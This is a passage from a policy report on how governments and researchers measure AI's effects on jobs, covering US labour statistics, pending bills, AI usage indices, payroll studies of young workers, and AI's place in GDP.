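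Late answers cause a different problem in the employer survey. BLS publishes its first estimate from the employers who reply in time, revises it over the next two months, and once a year aligns the total with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers. In September 2025, a preliminary alignment lowered the estimate of March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. If AI had eliminated half a million jobs in the year to that March, the monthly figures might not have shown it, and the correction would not have shown the cause.

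President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on 1 August 2025, hours after the Bureau cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. He accused her without evidence of rigging the data, as Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* noted. Economists across the political spectrum warned that interference could undermine confidence in the figures. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, instead attributes the loss of trust to a large downward revision published after the 2024 election. The Bureau had no confirmed commissioner for a year, until the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, in August 2026.

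A pre-announced publication calendar would strengthen the British Institute, but BLS had one and it did not protect McEntarfer. She was fired over figures that BLS published on schedule. An official about to report that AI was destroying jobs faster than the White House had forecast would know that the same could happen to them.

The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 left a permanent gap in the US unemployment rate, which has no figure for October, the first missing month since the monthly series began in 1948. Interviewers did not carry out that month's household survey, and people recall a particular week less reliably when they are interviewed long afterwards. BLS collected October's payroll figures later, because employers keep records. A benefit triggered automatically by a three-month average of the unemployment rate would have needed a fallback rule, because no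 complete average existed for October, November or December.

The Bureau is meanwhile shrinking. In its budget request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave the following figures, with staff in full-time equivalents:

| Fiscal year | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,019 | $704.0m |
| 2026 | 1,773 | $708.5m |
| 2027 (request) | 1,754 | $668.0m |

That is a 13% fall in staff over two years, while Congress and the Department of Labor want the Bureau to cover AI as well.

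The Federal Reserve relies on US labour statistics to set interest rates. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep pace with the economy, and in the summer of 2026 he launched a task force to look for new sources of more timely data. Private data could be faster, but it would not replace the official surveys, because analysts need representative data to check whether a payroll company's customers or a website's job advertisements reflect the wider economy.

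### The AI Workforce Hub

The Department of Labor's main plan for tracking AI's effects on work is the AI Workforce Hub. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the Department responsible for the Hub, working with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP. Officials want the Hub to publish recurring analyses and plan for a range of possible AI effects, much like the British Institute. The Hub's findings are meant to inform training and education programmes.

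The Hub has taken longer to open than the Department expected. Sonderling, then the deputy secretary, wrote in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025) that it would launch in January 2026. In April the Department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, promised it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In July the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page still described the Hub in the future tense. It appears not to have opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. The British government opened its Institute about three months after announcing it, though without the data.

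The Department has spent much of the time recruiting companies. "The government does not have the data," Sonderling told Axios. He said that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the firms sharing information about how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go, and that the Department had signed memoranda of understanding with many technology companies. He promised that the findings would be public. The Hub's page lists 41 founding partners, including employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo, the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, and Workday and UKG, which sell payroll and staffing software.

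The list includes neither Anthropic nor any trade union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder". A memorandum of understanding generally records an intention and gives the government little to enforce, so companies can withhold whatever embarrasses them from the Hub, as they can under the British agreements. The Hub's political leaders have also already taken a view. Sonderling expects AI to augment jobs and create new ones, and he would be the one presenting any evidence to the contrary.

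The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a four-part design for the Hub in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published in December 2025. First, the Hub would make agreements with AI developers for anonymised usage statistics that researchers could link to employment, earnings and hiring by occupation. Second, it would make similar agreements with payroll and hiring platforms for data on jobs, wages and the skills employers want. Third, BLS and the Census Bureau would add AI questions to the household survey and questions about AI spending to an annual survey of businesses, and keep the AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Fourth, a small committee of unpaid economists would analyse the combined data and produce regular forecasts.

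Each part would cover a gap in the others. If usage statistics showed that claims processing with AI had doubled in six months, payroll data could show whether firms had started hiring fewer claims clerks. The household survey would pick up clerks who use AI from companies that don't share usage data. The economists would have to publish their forecasts, so that readers could later check them.

The weak point of GovAI's design is that it links records by occupation, whereas Johnson's "holy grail" joins them firm by firm, as in the Calder example. Economists could compare claims clerks with electricians, but a fall in clerks' jobs might come from high interest rates or a bad year for insurance rather than from AI. The advantage of linking by occupation is that no company needs to reveal its name. Palagashvili suggested making firm-level comparisons without new agreements by connecting businesses'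 survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, since the Census Bureau already holds both kinds of record. Senator Todd Young's office also urged the two statistical agencies, in a letter, to link data across agencies.

### Five bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced at least five bills to improve US labour statistics. The bills differ most in whether they would require anyone outside government to report information.

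| Bill | What it would collect | From whom | Compulsory? | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly counts of layoffs and other job changes due to AI | Larger companies and federal agencies | Yes | Mostly falls on employers | Introduced in the Senate, November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI statements in layoff notices, AI usage data, new survey answers | Employers, AI companies, survey respondents | Layoff statements only | $53.5m over 2026–30 | Senate hearing, July 2026 |
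| Workforce Transparency Act | AI use by task, place and age group | AI providers and their business customers | No | No sum stated | Introduced in the Senate, May 2026 |
| AI DATA Act | Job turnover, time use, careers, business adoption of AI | Existing survey samples | Only for the agencies | Open-ended | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| AWARE Act | Statistics on AI use at work | BLS would decide | Only for BLS | No sum stated | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |

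The AI DATA Act would do the most to strengthen the surveys. JOLTS, the time-use survey and the long-term studies that follow the same people through their careers are among the government's main sources of labour data. Some have no express basis in law, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Kelly's office, 2026), so a future administration short of money could drop them more easily. The bill would require BLS to run the surveys permanently and to break JOLTS down by occupation. It would also require the Census Bureau to publish quarterly figures for ten years on business adoption of AI and its effects on hiring.

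Representative Tim Walberg's AWARE Act, a much shorter bill, would amend a 1913 law to add "full and complete statistics" on AI use to the Bureau's duties, and give BLS 18 months to start collecting them. The CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*, from a group representing heads of human resources, reported that the House Education and Workforce Committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 14 three days after its introduction. Only one Democrat on the committee supported it. The bill would let statisticians choose their methods but give them no extra money for the work.

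Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd drafted the Workforce Transparency Act with companies' concerns in mind. AI providers and their business customers could submit statistics on what people use AI for, by task, region and age group, for a public database. They could not submit information about particular employers or anything their contracts treat as confidential, and the data would have to be at least 91 days old. Federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company, though the Labor Department could sue over deliberate misrepresentation. These terms might persuade more firms to take part, but they would also rule out linking the data to individual firms' payrolls. The bill's most useful provision may be a working group on publishing figures that combine age with occupation, which economists need to study entry-level jobs.

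The PREPARE Act, which Senator Banks introduced in December 2025 with bipartisan support, has the widest scope. It would set up the Hub by law, let the Labor Department hire up to 20 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, and add AI questions to five federal surveys. The Census Bureau would have to publish figures on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI may affect, or explain publicly why it could not. Companies that volunteered usage data would get a promise that regulators could not use it against them, including in antitrust cases.

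The bill would also make the government's job forecasts easier to check. For at least 15 occupations, forecasters would publish a range of likely employment two, four and eight years ahead, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile. If they judged their uncertainty correctly, actual employment should fall within the range about 60% of the time, or for nine of 15 occupations. If it did for 14, the ranges would be too wide to help a training college decide which courses to run. If it did for only three, the forecasters would have been overconfident. The Department would compare their record with simpler benchmarks, possibly including trend lines or forecasts from AI models.

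The PREPARE Act would provide $53.5 million, or about $11 million a year. Britain, whose economy is about an eighth as large, is spending roughly the same on its Institute. About a third of the money would go to the occupational forecasts, and the bill would provide nothing extra for the Hub or the new survey questions. In a single year of the same period, the administration wants to cut the BLS budget by $40.5 million. If BLS is given new duties without money for them, it could have to drop something else, perhaps part of a sample that is already too small to detect changes in one occupation.

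Congress appears not to have passed any of the five by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when bills that have not passed lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the 18 months that the AWARE Act gives BLS would start only after a new version became law.

### Can employers tell which layoffs AI caused?

Both bills that would require private employers to report depend on attributing layoffs to AI. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Warner and Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Labor Department publish a quarterly report on layoffs linked to AI at companies and federal agencies, according to FedScoop. The PREPARE Act would add to the notices that employers with at least 100 workers must already give, usually 60 days before a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor", employers would have to disclose this in the notice, describe the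 type of AI and its use, estimate the percentage of the job losses that AI caused, and list any efforts to retrain staff. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the law.

In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. To take an invented example, suppose an American insurer installs an AI system and loses a large client in the same quarter, then dismisses 100 clerks. Suppose its managers also know that either event alone would have eliminated 60 jobs, because 20 of the jobs would have gone in either case. They could honestly report AI's share of the layoffs as 60% if they count AI first, or 40% if they count it after the lost client.

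The Labor Department could fix the arithmetic with a rule, for example that employers split the overlap equally and report 50%. But it could not supply the two figures of 60, because the insurer could know them only by running its business for a year with the client and the AI, and again with neither. Researchers can approximate this by comparing many firms, but a single employer filling in a form cannot.

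Employers also have reasons to misstate whether AI caused a layoff. Managers may sound efficient to investors if they blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, while a company that sells to the public may prefer to blame the economy. New York State added a question about AI and automation to its layoff notices in March 2025. Employers filed hundreds of notices over the following months, and none ticked the box. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that US employers had publicly attributed to AI. Either New York's employers were an exception or companies describe layoffs differently on an official form.

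Mass-layoff notices would miss many job losses to AI even if every employer answered accurately. The law generally counts a mass layoff when a site loses at least 500 jobs, or at least 50 if they make up a third of its staff. Calder Mutual, the imagined insurer in Leeds, lost 40 of its 1,000 jobs to AI, partly by not replacing people who left, so in the United States it would not have filed a notice. The law also treats the closure of a whole site separately from a mass layoff, so under the PREPARE Act's current wording an insurer that shut its entire claims office might not have to mention AI. The Clarity Act would go further by including jobs that employers decide not to fill because of AI, but managers would find those even harder to attribute, since nobody has lost a job.

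There is still a good case for making firms report, since those with the worst news are the least likely to volunteer it. A mandatory notice also reaches affected workers weeks before their jobs end, which no statistical survey does. Much of what the PREPARE Act would require firms to report doesn't depend on judging why jobs were lost. An insurer, for example, knows which AI system it bought, what it uses the system for and what retraining it offered. It could also report when the system went live and which occupations it was cutting.

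Congress could therefore require firms to report those facts and drop the percentage. Statisticians would then estimate AI's share from wage records by comparing firms, as in the Calder example. This would take longer than reading a percentage off a form. The form would also need to reach firms that are not dismissing anyone, because the comparison requires them and much of the change so far seems to be in hiring. The Census Bureau's business survey is the obvious way to reach them, and federal law already allows the Bureau to make some of its business surveys compulsory.

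## AI usage logs and payroll records: what company data show about jobs

Private companies already hold much of the data that governments are negotiating to get. AI developers have logs of what people ask their models to do, and payroll processors have monthly records of whom their clients employ, including each worker's age and job. Since 2025, economists have used both kinds of record to study whether AI has reduced employment among young workers.

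Whether AI has displaced beginners in office jobs is a good test of current monitoring. Beginners do a lot of the routine written work that chatbots handle well, so AI would probably displace them first. If the available data can't show whether that has happened, the data are unlikely to give much warning of displacement among other workers.

### From conversations to statistics

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on use of its model Claude, and OpenAI has a similar series for ChatGPT called Signals. Suppose a claims clerk pastes a customer's letter into Claude and asks for a draft reply. If Anthropic's software samples that conversation, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about the anonymised transcript. The questions include whether the request was for work, study or personal life, how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded (Anthropic 2026). The software also matches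 the request to the nearest entry in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. It then combines many conversations and drops any category with too few of them, so that the published tables don't expose the clerk or the customer.

Claude also labels conversations as automation or augmentation. In an automated conversation, the user hands over the task and gives little further input, or only passes back corrections. In an augmented one, the user stays involved, for example by asking questions or planning the work with Claude. In November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Automation was more common when companies' own software sent requests to Claude.

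An automated conversation doesn't mean that anyone lost work, because a shopkeeper who has Claude write all her invoices may never have employed a bookkeeper. Anthropic surveyed its users in 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. One in ten respondents thought they would likely lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women.

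For Signals, OpenAI takes a million messages a month from adults with personal ChatGPT accounts and uses software to sort them by subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) added a breakdown of work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. About 32% of all messages in September were for work, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). In the average country, the ten most common activities made up 51% of classified work messages, down from 56% in early 2025, so people are bringing a wider range of work tasks to ChatGPT.

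The largest gap in Signals is business use. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This omission probably helps explain why programming came only ninth among French work uses in Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026). Anthropic's data include requests from companies' software, but only those sent to it directly, so an insurer that buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon would not appear.

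OpenAI analyses its business customers separately. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex use on both organisational and personal accounts and found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that weekly requests per active business user had risen 3.5-fold since April for its most capable models and 1.4-fold for all its models. Use is deepening, but neither study shows whether these firms are hiring.

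An index of this kind also classifies tasks, not people. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things. Results can also depend heavily on method. Researchers from OpenAI and Harvard estimated that 24% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 sought information. The Signals figure for June 2025 was 18.3%. Search Engine Journal found that the two used the same instructions to classify messages, but they sampled messages and averaged the results differently. The gap of almost six points between them is larger than the five-point fall in the share of the top ten activities.

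### What payroll records show about young workers

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the firms that appear in a sample of ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

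The payroll data show no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed groups in 2022, there were 890 in 2026. There would have been 1,100 if their employment had grown as fast as it did for young workers in the other groups. That 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure, up from 15% in the July 2025 data. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

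Young people's chances of leaving or losing a job fell over the same period, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, as the imagined insurer Calder Mutual did when it stopped taking on trainee clerks. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and unexposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's Index to classify occupations by how people use Claude in them. In occupations where use was one standard deviation more automated, young workers' employment grew about ten percentage points less. More augmented use was not associated with slower growth for young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office hiring would follow the pattern of Claude use. However,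 this important result in labour economics depends on data from one company's customers, classified by that company's own model.

### Is AI the cause?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson's team controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs stayed at about 18 points. That control may be too weak, because it is based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, while many of the exposed jobs are in offices. The timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation,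 because the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

The pandemic also makes these data harder to interpret. Young people's employment in exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the gain, so by November 2022 the gap between the two groups was back to its 2018–19 level. The other 17 points have taken employment in exposed jobs well below that level relative to other jobs.

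Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, roughly halving the gap from 18 points to nine. The control may remove a real effect of AI, which is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. It may also remove an unrelated effect, such as the harm that school and university closures did to recent graduates. The two effects are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group.

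Small firms, shops and restaurants are under-represented among ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the ADP sample shows a 13-point gap in young people's employment growth between exposed and unexposed jobs. The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, shows a gap of only about two points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Some graduates who would once have gone to a bank may now work in a hospital's billing office. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also accounts for part of the difference.

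A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker used government records and found less hiring of young people in industries exposed to AI right after ChatGPT's release. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some of those trends may have started earlier.

Nordic registers cover nearly every worker, so they offer a cleaner check on the American findings. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the American analysis on the whole Finnish population and found no systematic effect. A Norwegian study with data going back to 2015 found effects too small to be statistically significant, though it also reported signs that entry might become harder (*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). In Sweden, *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues,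 2026) found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% relative to other jobs by early 2025, with no fall in employers' overall demand for labour. The gap in the ADP data was 15% a few months later. The Nordic results suggest that AI's effect on beginners, if it is real, is smaller than the American headline figure or varies a lot between countries.

Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs* reports that Ireland's finance ministry found slower employment growth over two years in sectors with the most AI-exposed jobs, with young workers affected most. The most exposed sectors in Ireland, finance and information technology, depend heavily on foreign companies, so a hiring slowdown at a few multinationals could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

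### Comparing firms and workers that use AI

All these studies compare occupations or sectors, which differ in many ways besides AI. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by economists at Denmark's central bank, instead compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry and size class that never did. It links a survey of technology use at about 4,000 firms to monthly records of some 800,000 workers from 2018 to 2025, and measures how far each firm's employment departed from its pre-2023 growth trend.

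After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below trend, while average wages had not changed. The shortfall was largest among people under 30 and the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring, as in the American data. A firm can be 8% below trend without shrinking. If a firm of 100 people had been growing by 5% a year, it would have about 110 after two more years on that trend, and 8% below that is about 101.

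The figure depends on the trend the adopters would have followed without AI. They tend to be larger and more productive firms, and if they had grown unusually fast after the pandemic, an ordinary slowdown would look like an effect of AI. Reweighting the other firms to resemble the adopters more closely raised the estimate to about 14%, so the choice of comparison group matters a good deal.

Workers can also move between the two groups of firms. Suppose adopters and non-adopters would each have employed 1,000 workers, but 40 people join non-adopters instead of adopters. The adopters then have 960 workers and the non-adopters 1,040, a gap of 80, although nobody is out of work. Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on Danish employment as a whole, and suggested that people were finding jobs elsewhere.

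An earlier Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly records up to December 2024. Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%. But some users' tasks did change. RFBerlin, the research institute that published the latest version, reports in its summary of the study that one in five users at workplaces that supported AI had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output.

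The two Danish results are compatible. If a firm responds to AI by not replacing juniors who leave, the staff who remain can keep the same hours and pay while the firm shrinks relative to its trend. Comparing AI users with non-users would not detect this, because everyone in both groups already has a job.

### Small groups inside large totals

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing and compares this with the years after earlier technologies arrived. If clerks fell from 40% to 35% of workers and nurses rose from 60% to 65%, the mix would have shifted by five points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that by June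 2026 the Lab still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

This doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A shortfall of 210 per 1,000 among that 57% comes to 12% of the age group, or at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Even if all these workers had gone into other occupations, the national occupational mix would have shifted by only about a percentage point. The Lab's method would detect large displacement across the whole workforce, but it can't rule out serious displacement among beginners.

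Brookings describes an analysis of the US household survey in which unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so its unemployment figures by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job.

| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Result | Would a beginner nobody hired show up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% shortfall | Yes, as a smaller headcount |
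| Lodefalk and colleagues | Young Swedes in more and less exposed jobs | Early 2025 | 5.5% relative fall | Yes |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms with and without AI | 2025 | 8% below trend | Yes, though they may have a job at another firm |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours | No |
| Budget Lab at Yale | US occupational mix now and after earlier technologies | June 2026 | No unusual change | Barely |

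Layoffs may be starting to matter too. A study of Californian unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson's team, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI. If that continues, the blind spot in the household survey will matter less, because people who lose a job have an occupation on record.

Current monitoring detected the gap fairly quickly. The first payroll study came out about a month after its last data, and the Stanford lab now updates the main figures monthly. But nobody can yet say how much of the gap AI caused, which a minister would need to know to choose between retraining for claims clerks and cheaper credit for their employers.

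### What evidence would settle it

Brynjolfsson's team describes its ideal data set as frequent records of everyone's employment, age and occupation. To tell whether AI caused changes in employment, researchers would also need to know when each firm started using AI and how heavily. They can't get this from ADP's data because ADP removes firms' identities before researchers see the records. Denmark comes closest, with a survey that asks firms whether they use AI and what for. But the central bank's economists sorted firms only into adopters and non-adopters, so a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions may have counted the same as one that had reorganized a department around AI.

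If researchers knew when each firm adopted AI, they could test much more precisely whether AI is responsible for the slowdown in hiring beginners. If it is, hiring of beginners should slow at each firm after that firm adopts AI, whether in 2023 or 2026. Interest rates or the after-effects of the pandemic should instead slow hiring at similar firms at about the same time, regardless of when they adopted AI.

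Anthropic can already track both AI use and employment within its own company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. Junior roles fell from 27% to 9% of technical hiring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer juniors were hired. At those percentages, a company that went from 100 technical hires a year to 300 would hire 27 juniors in both years. Anthropic is also so unusual, and growing so fast, that no other firm offers a good comparison.

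Even with perfect records, comparing adopters with other firms could mislead, because firms choose when to adopt. An AI company could avoid this problem by offering a discount to randomly chosen firms and letting a statistical office compare their payrolls with those of firms that got no offer. The experiment would have to be large, perhaps several thousand firms. If the discount raised adoption from 40% of firms to 60%, and adoption reduced a firm's employment by 8%, average employment in the two groups would differ by only 1.6%. Firms' headcounts vary by far more than that for other reasons. The experiment would also miss effects on the wider economy, such as rivals hiring the people whom adopters turned away.

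### Should AI companies have to share their data?

Everything AI companies have published about usage so far has been voluntary. This has worked fairly well. Outside economists can download much of the data, and the payroll study would be weaker without it. The companies can also change their methods quickly. In June, Anthropic said that chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude, because so much work had moved to agents that run for hours. Data collected under a law written two years earlier around "conversations" would not have captured that shift.

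But voluntary publication lets a company leave out business use, change a series or stop it. OpenAI revised earlier months of Signals in October without giving a reason, according to Search Engine Journal. In mid-November, the public Economic Index dashboard on Anthropic's website still showed a last update of 26 June. Everyone who wrote the Codex study was an OpenAI employee or paid contractor. ADP has a more distant relationship with the Stanford economists. It supports their lab financially, and it can review their papers only to prevent the disclosure of confidential information.

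Honest mistakes are also hard to find when only the company holds the original records. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to researchers studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. An Italian academic had noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report. Outsiders could not easily catch a similar error in Anthropic's or OpenAI's indices.

Goodger and Wierzbicka want a European law that would oblige AI companies to open usage data to researchers. The EU already has a similar law for social media, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study certain risks to society. Effects on employment don't clearly fit the risks it lists. The detailed rules for data that platforms don't publish took effect only in October 2025, three years after the Act. If an AI law took as long,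 it would come too late to help people entering work now. Britain could move faster, because a 2017 law already allows its Office for National Statistics to require larger companies to supply data it needs for official statistics.

Companies have reasonable objections to a broad duty to share data with researchers. Usage logs are sensitive, many business contracts restrict what a provider may do with them, and researchers with access to raw conversations would be an obvious target for thieves. Companies might also respond by keeping fewer records, which would leave less data to study.

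A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. To compare firms before and after adoption, a statistical office mainly needs to know which businesses pay for AI, when they started and roughly how much they use each month. Providers already keep these records for billing. The office could match them to payrolls and replace firms' names with codes, as the ONS already does with its own records, without anyone reading a prompt. Companies could keep publishing their task classifications voluntarily, since the freedom to change methods is an advantage in that work.

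The bills would still miss some firms. If Calder bought its claims system from a software company that built it on Claude, Anthropic's invoice would name the software company. A firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers pays no AI provider. To find these firms, statisticians would need a compulsory survey as well as the billing records.

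## AI GDP: counting AI in the national accounts

Billing records would show which firms buy AI and help statisticians measure how much the AI industry produces, which is hard to find in official figures. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year or a quarter. Finance ministries use GDP to forecast tax revenue, and central banks consult it when they set interest rates. If the national accounts recorded AI badly, both could misjudge a fast transition.

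### Where AI spending goes in GDP

To avoid counting the same thing twice, BEA adds up only final purchases: what households consume, businesses invest and governments buy, plus exports and minus imports. If a baker buys flour, BEA doesn't count the flour separately, because its cost is already in the price of the bread. Economists call the flour an intermediate input.

Chips and data centres count as investment. Suppose an American company buys a $100 server and $70 of the price goes to factories in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $70, so GDP rises by only $30. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that IT investment grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025, but that its net contribution to growth was much smaller because so much of the hardware was imported. Even after allowing for imports, Wells Fargo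 puts AI spending at about a quarter of US growth over the past year, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026). Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) calculates that five technology companies' capital spending equalled 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, though they spent some of it in other countries.

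Much of the computing that AI companies sell is an intermediate input, like the flour a bakery buys. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025), a paper by BEA staff, gives the example of a software design firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells a program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the design firm $75. If the tool halves the time the job takes, the gain ends up in the design firm's profits, where nobody can separate it from the firm's other profits. Firms' own work on AI can also go uncounted as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that accountants usually record the cost of cleaning up data or writing a library of prompts as a running expense, although the firm will use the results for years.

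Free use of a chatbot adds nothing to household consumption, because nobody pays for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates its value from online choice experiments that measured how much money Americans would accept to give up AI tools for a month. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of keen users account for most of the total. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page with the same title, which updates the estimate, put it at $183 billion in July, entirely because there were more users.

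This $183 billion is not a gap in GDP, because BEA counts only what people pay for a product. It treats tap water and coffee the same way, though people would also want a lot of money to give up either for a month.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek, whose scenarios appeared earlier, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada try to measure the AI sector as a whole. They imagine that every American AI data centre and research lab stands on one island, which buys electricity and labour from the rest of the country and sells it AI services. "AI GDP" is the island's GDP. Its output consists of inference (running finished models to answer requests) and training (developing new models, which counts as investment).

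The method starts with the electricity that AI data centres use. It estimates how many hours the chips ran from the mix of chips installed and the power each type draws, then multiplies those hours by the lowest hourly rent for each type. If a hypothetical site draws one megawatt all year, and each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.25 kilowatts, the site runs 800 chips for 8,760 hours each, or about 7 million chip-hours. That much computing would cost $14 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The method values the chips Google owns as if Google rented them.

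On this basis, American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 10.7 million, because newer chips do more work for each dollar. A year of computing equivalent to one H100 cost about $34,000 in 2023 and $20,500 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales as a check, and the two roughly agree after adjusting for geography.

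Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the computing goes to training, so they assume half.

The quality adjustment for inference uses prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Korinek and McKelvey sort the models into tiers by their performance on tests and track the lowest price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) in each tier. At fixed performance, prices fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as much output of the same quality (35 divided by 2.2). Since spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold, quality-adjusted inference grew about 39-fold.

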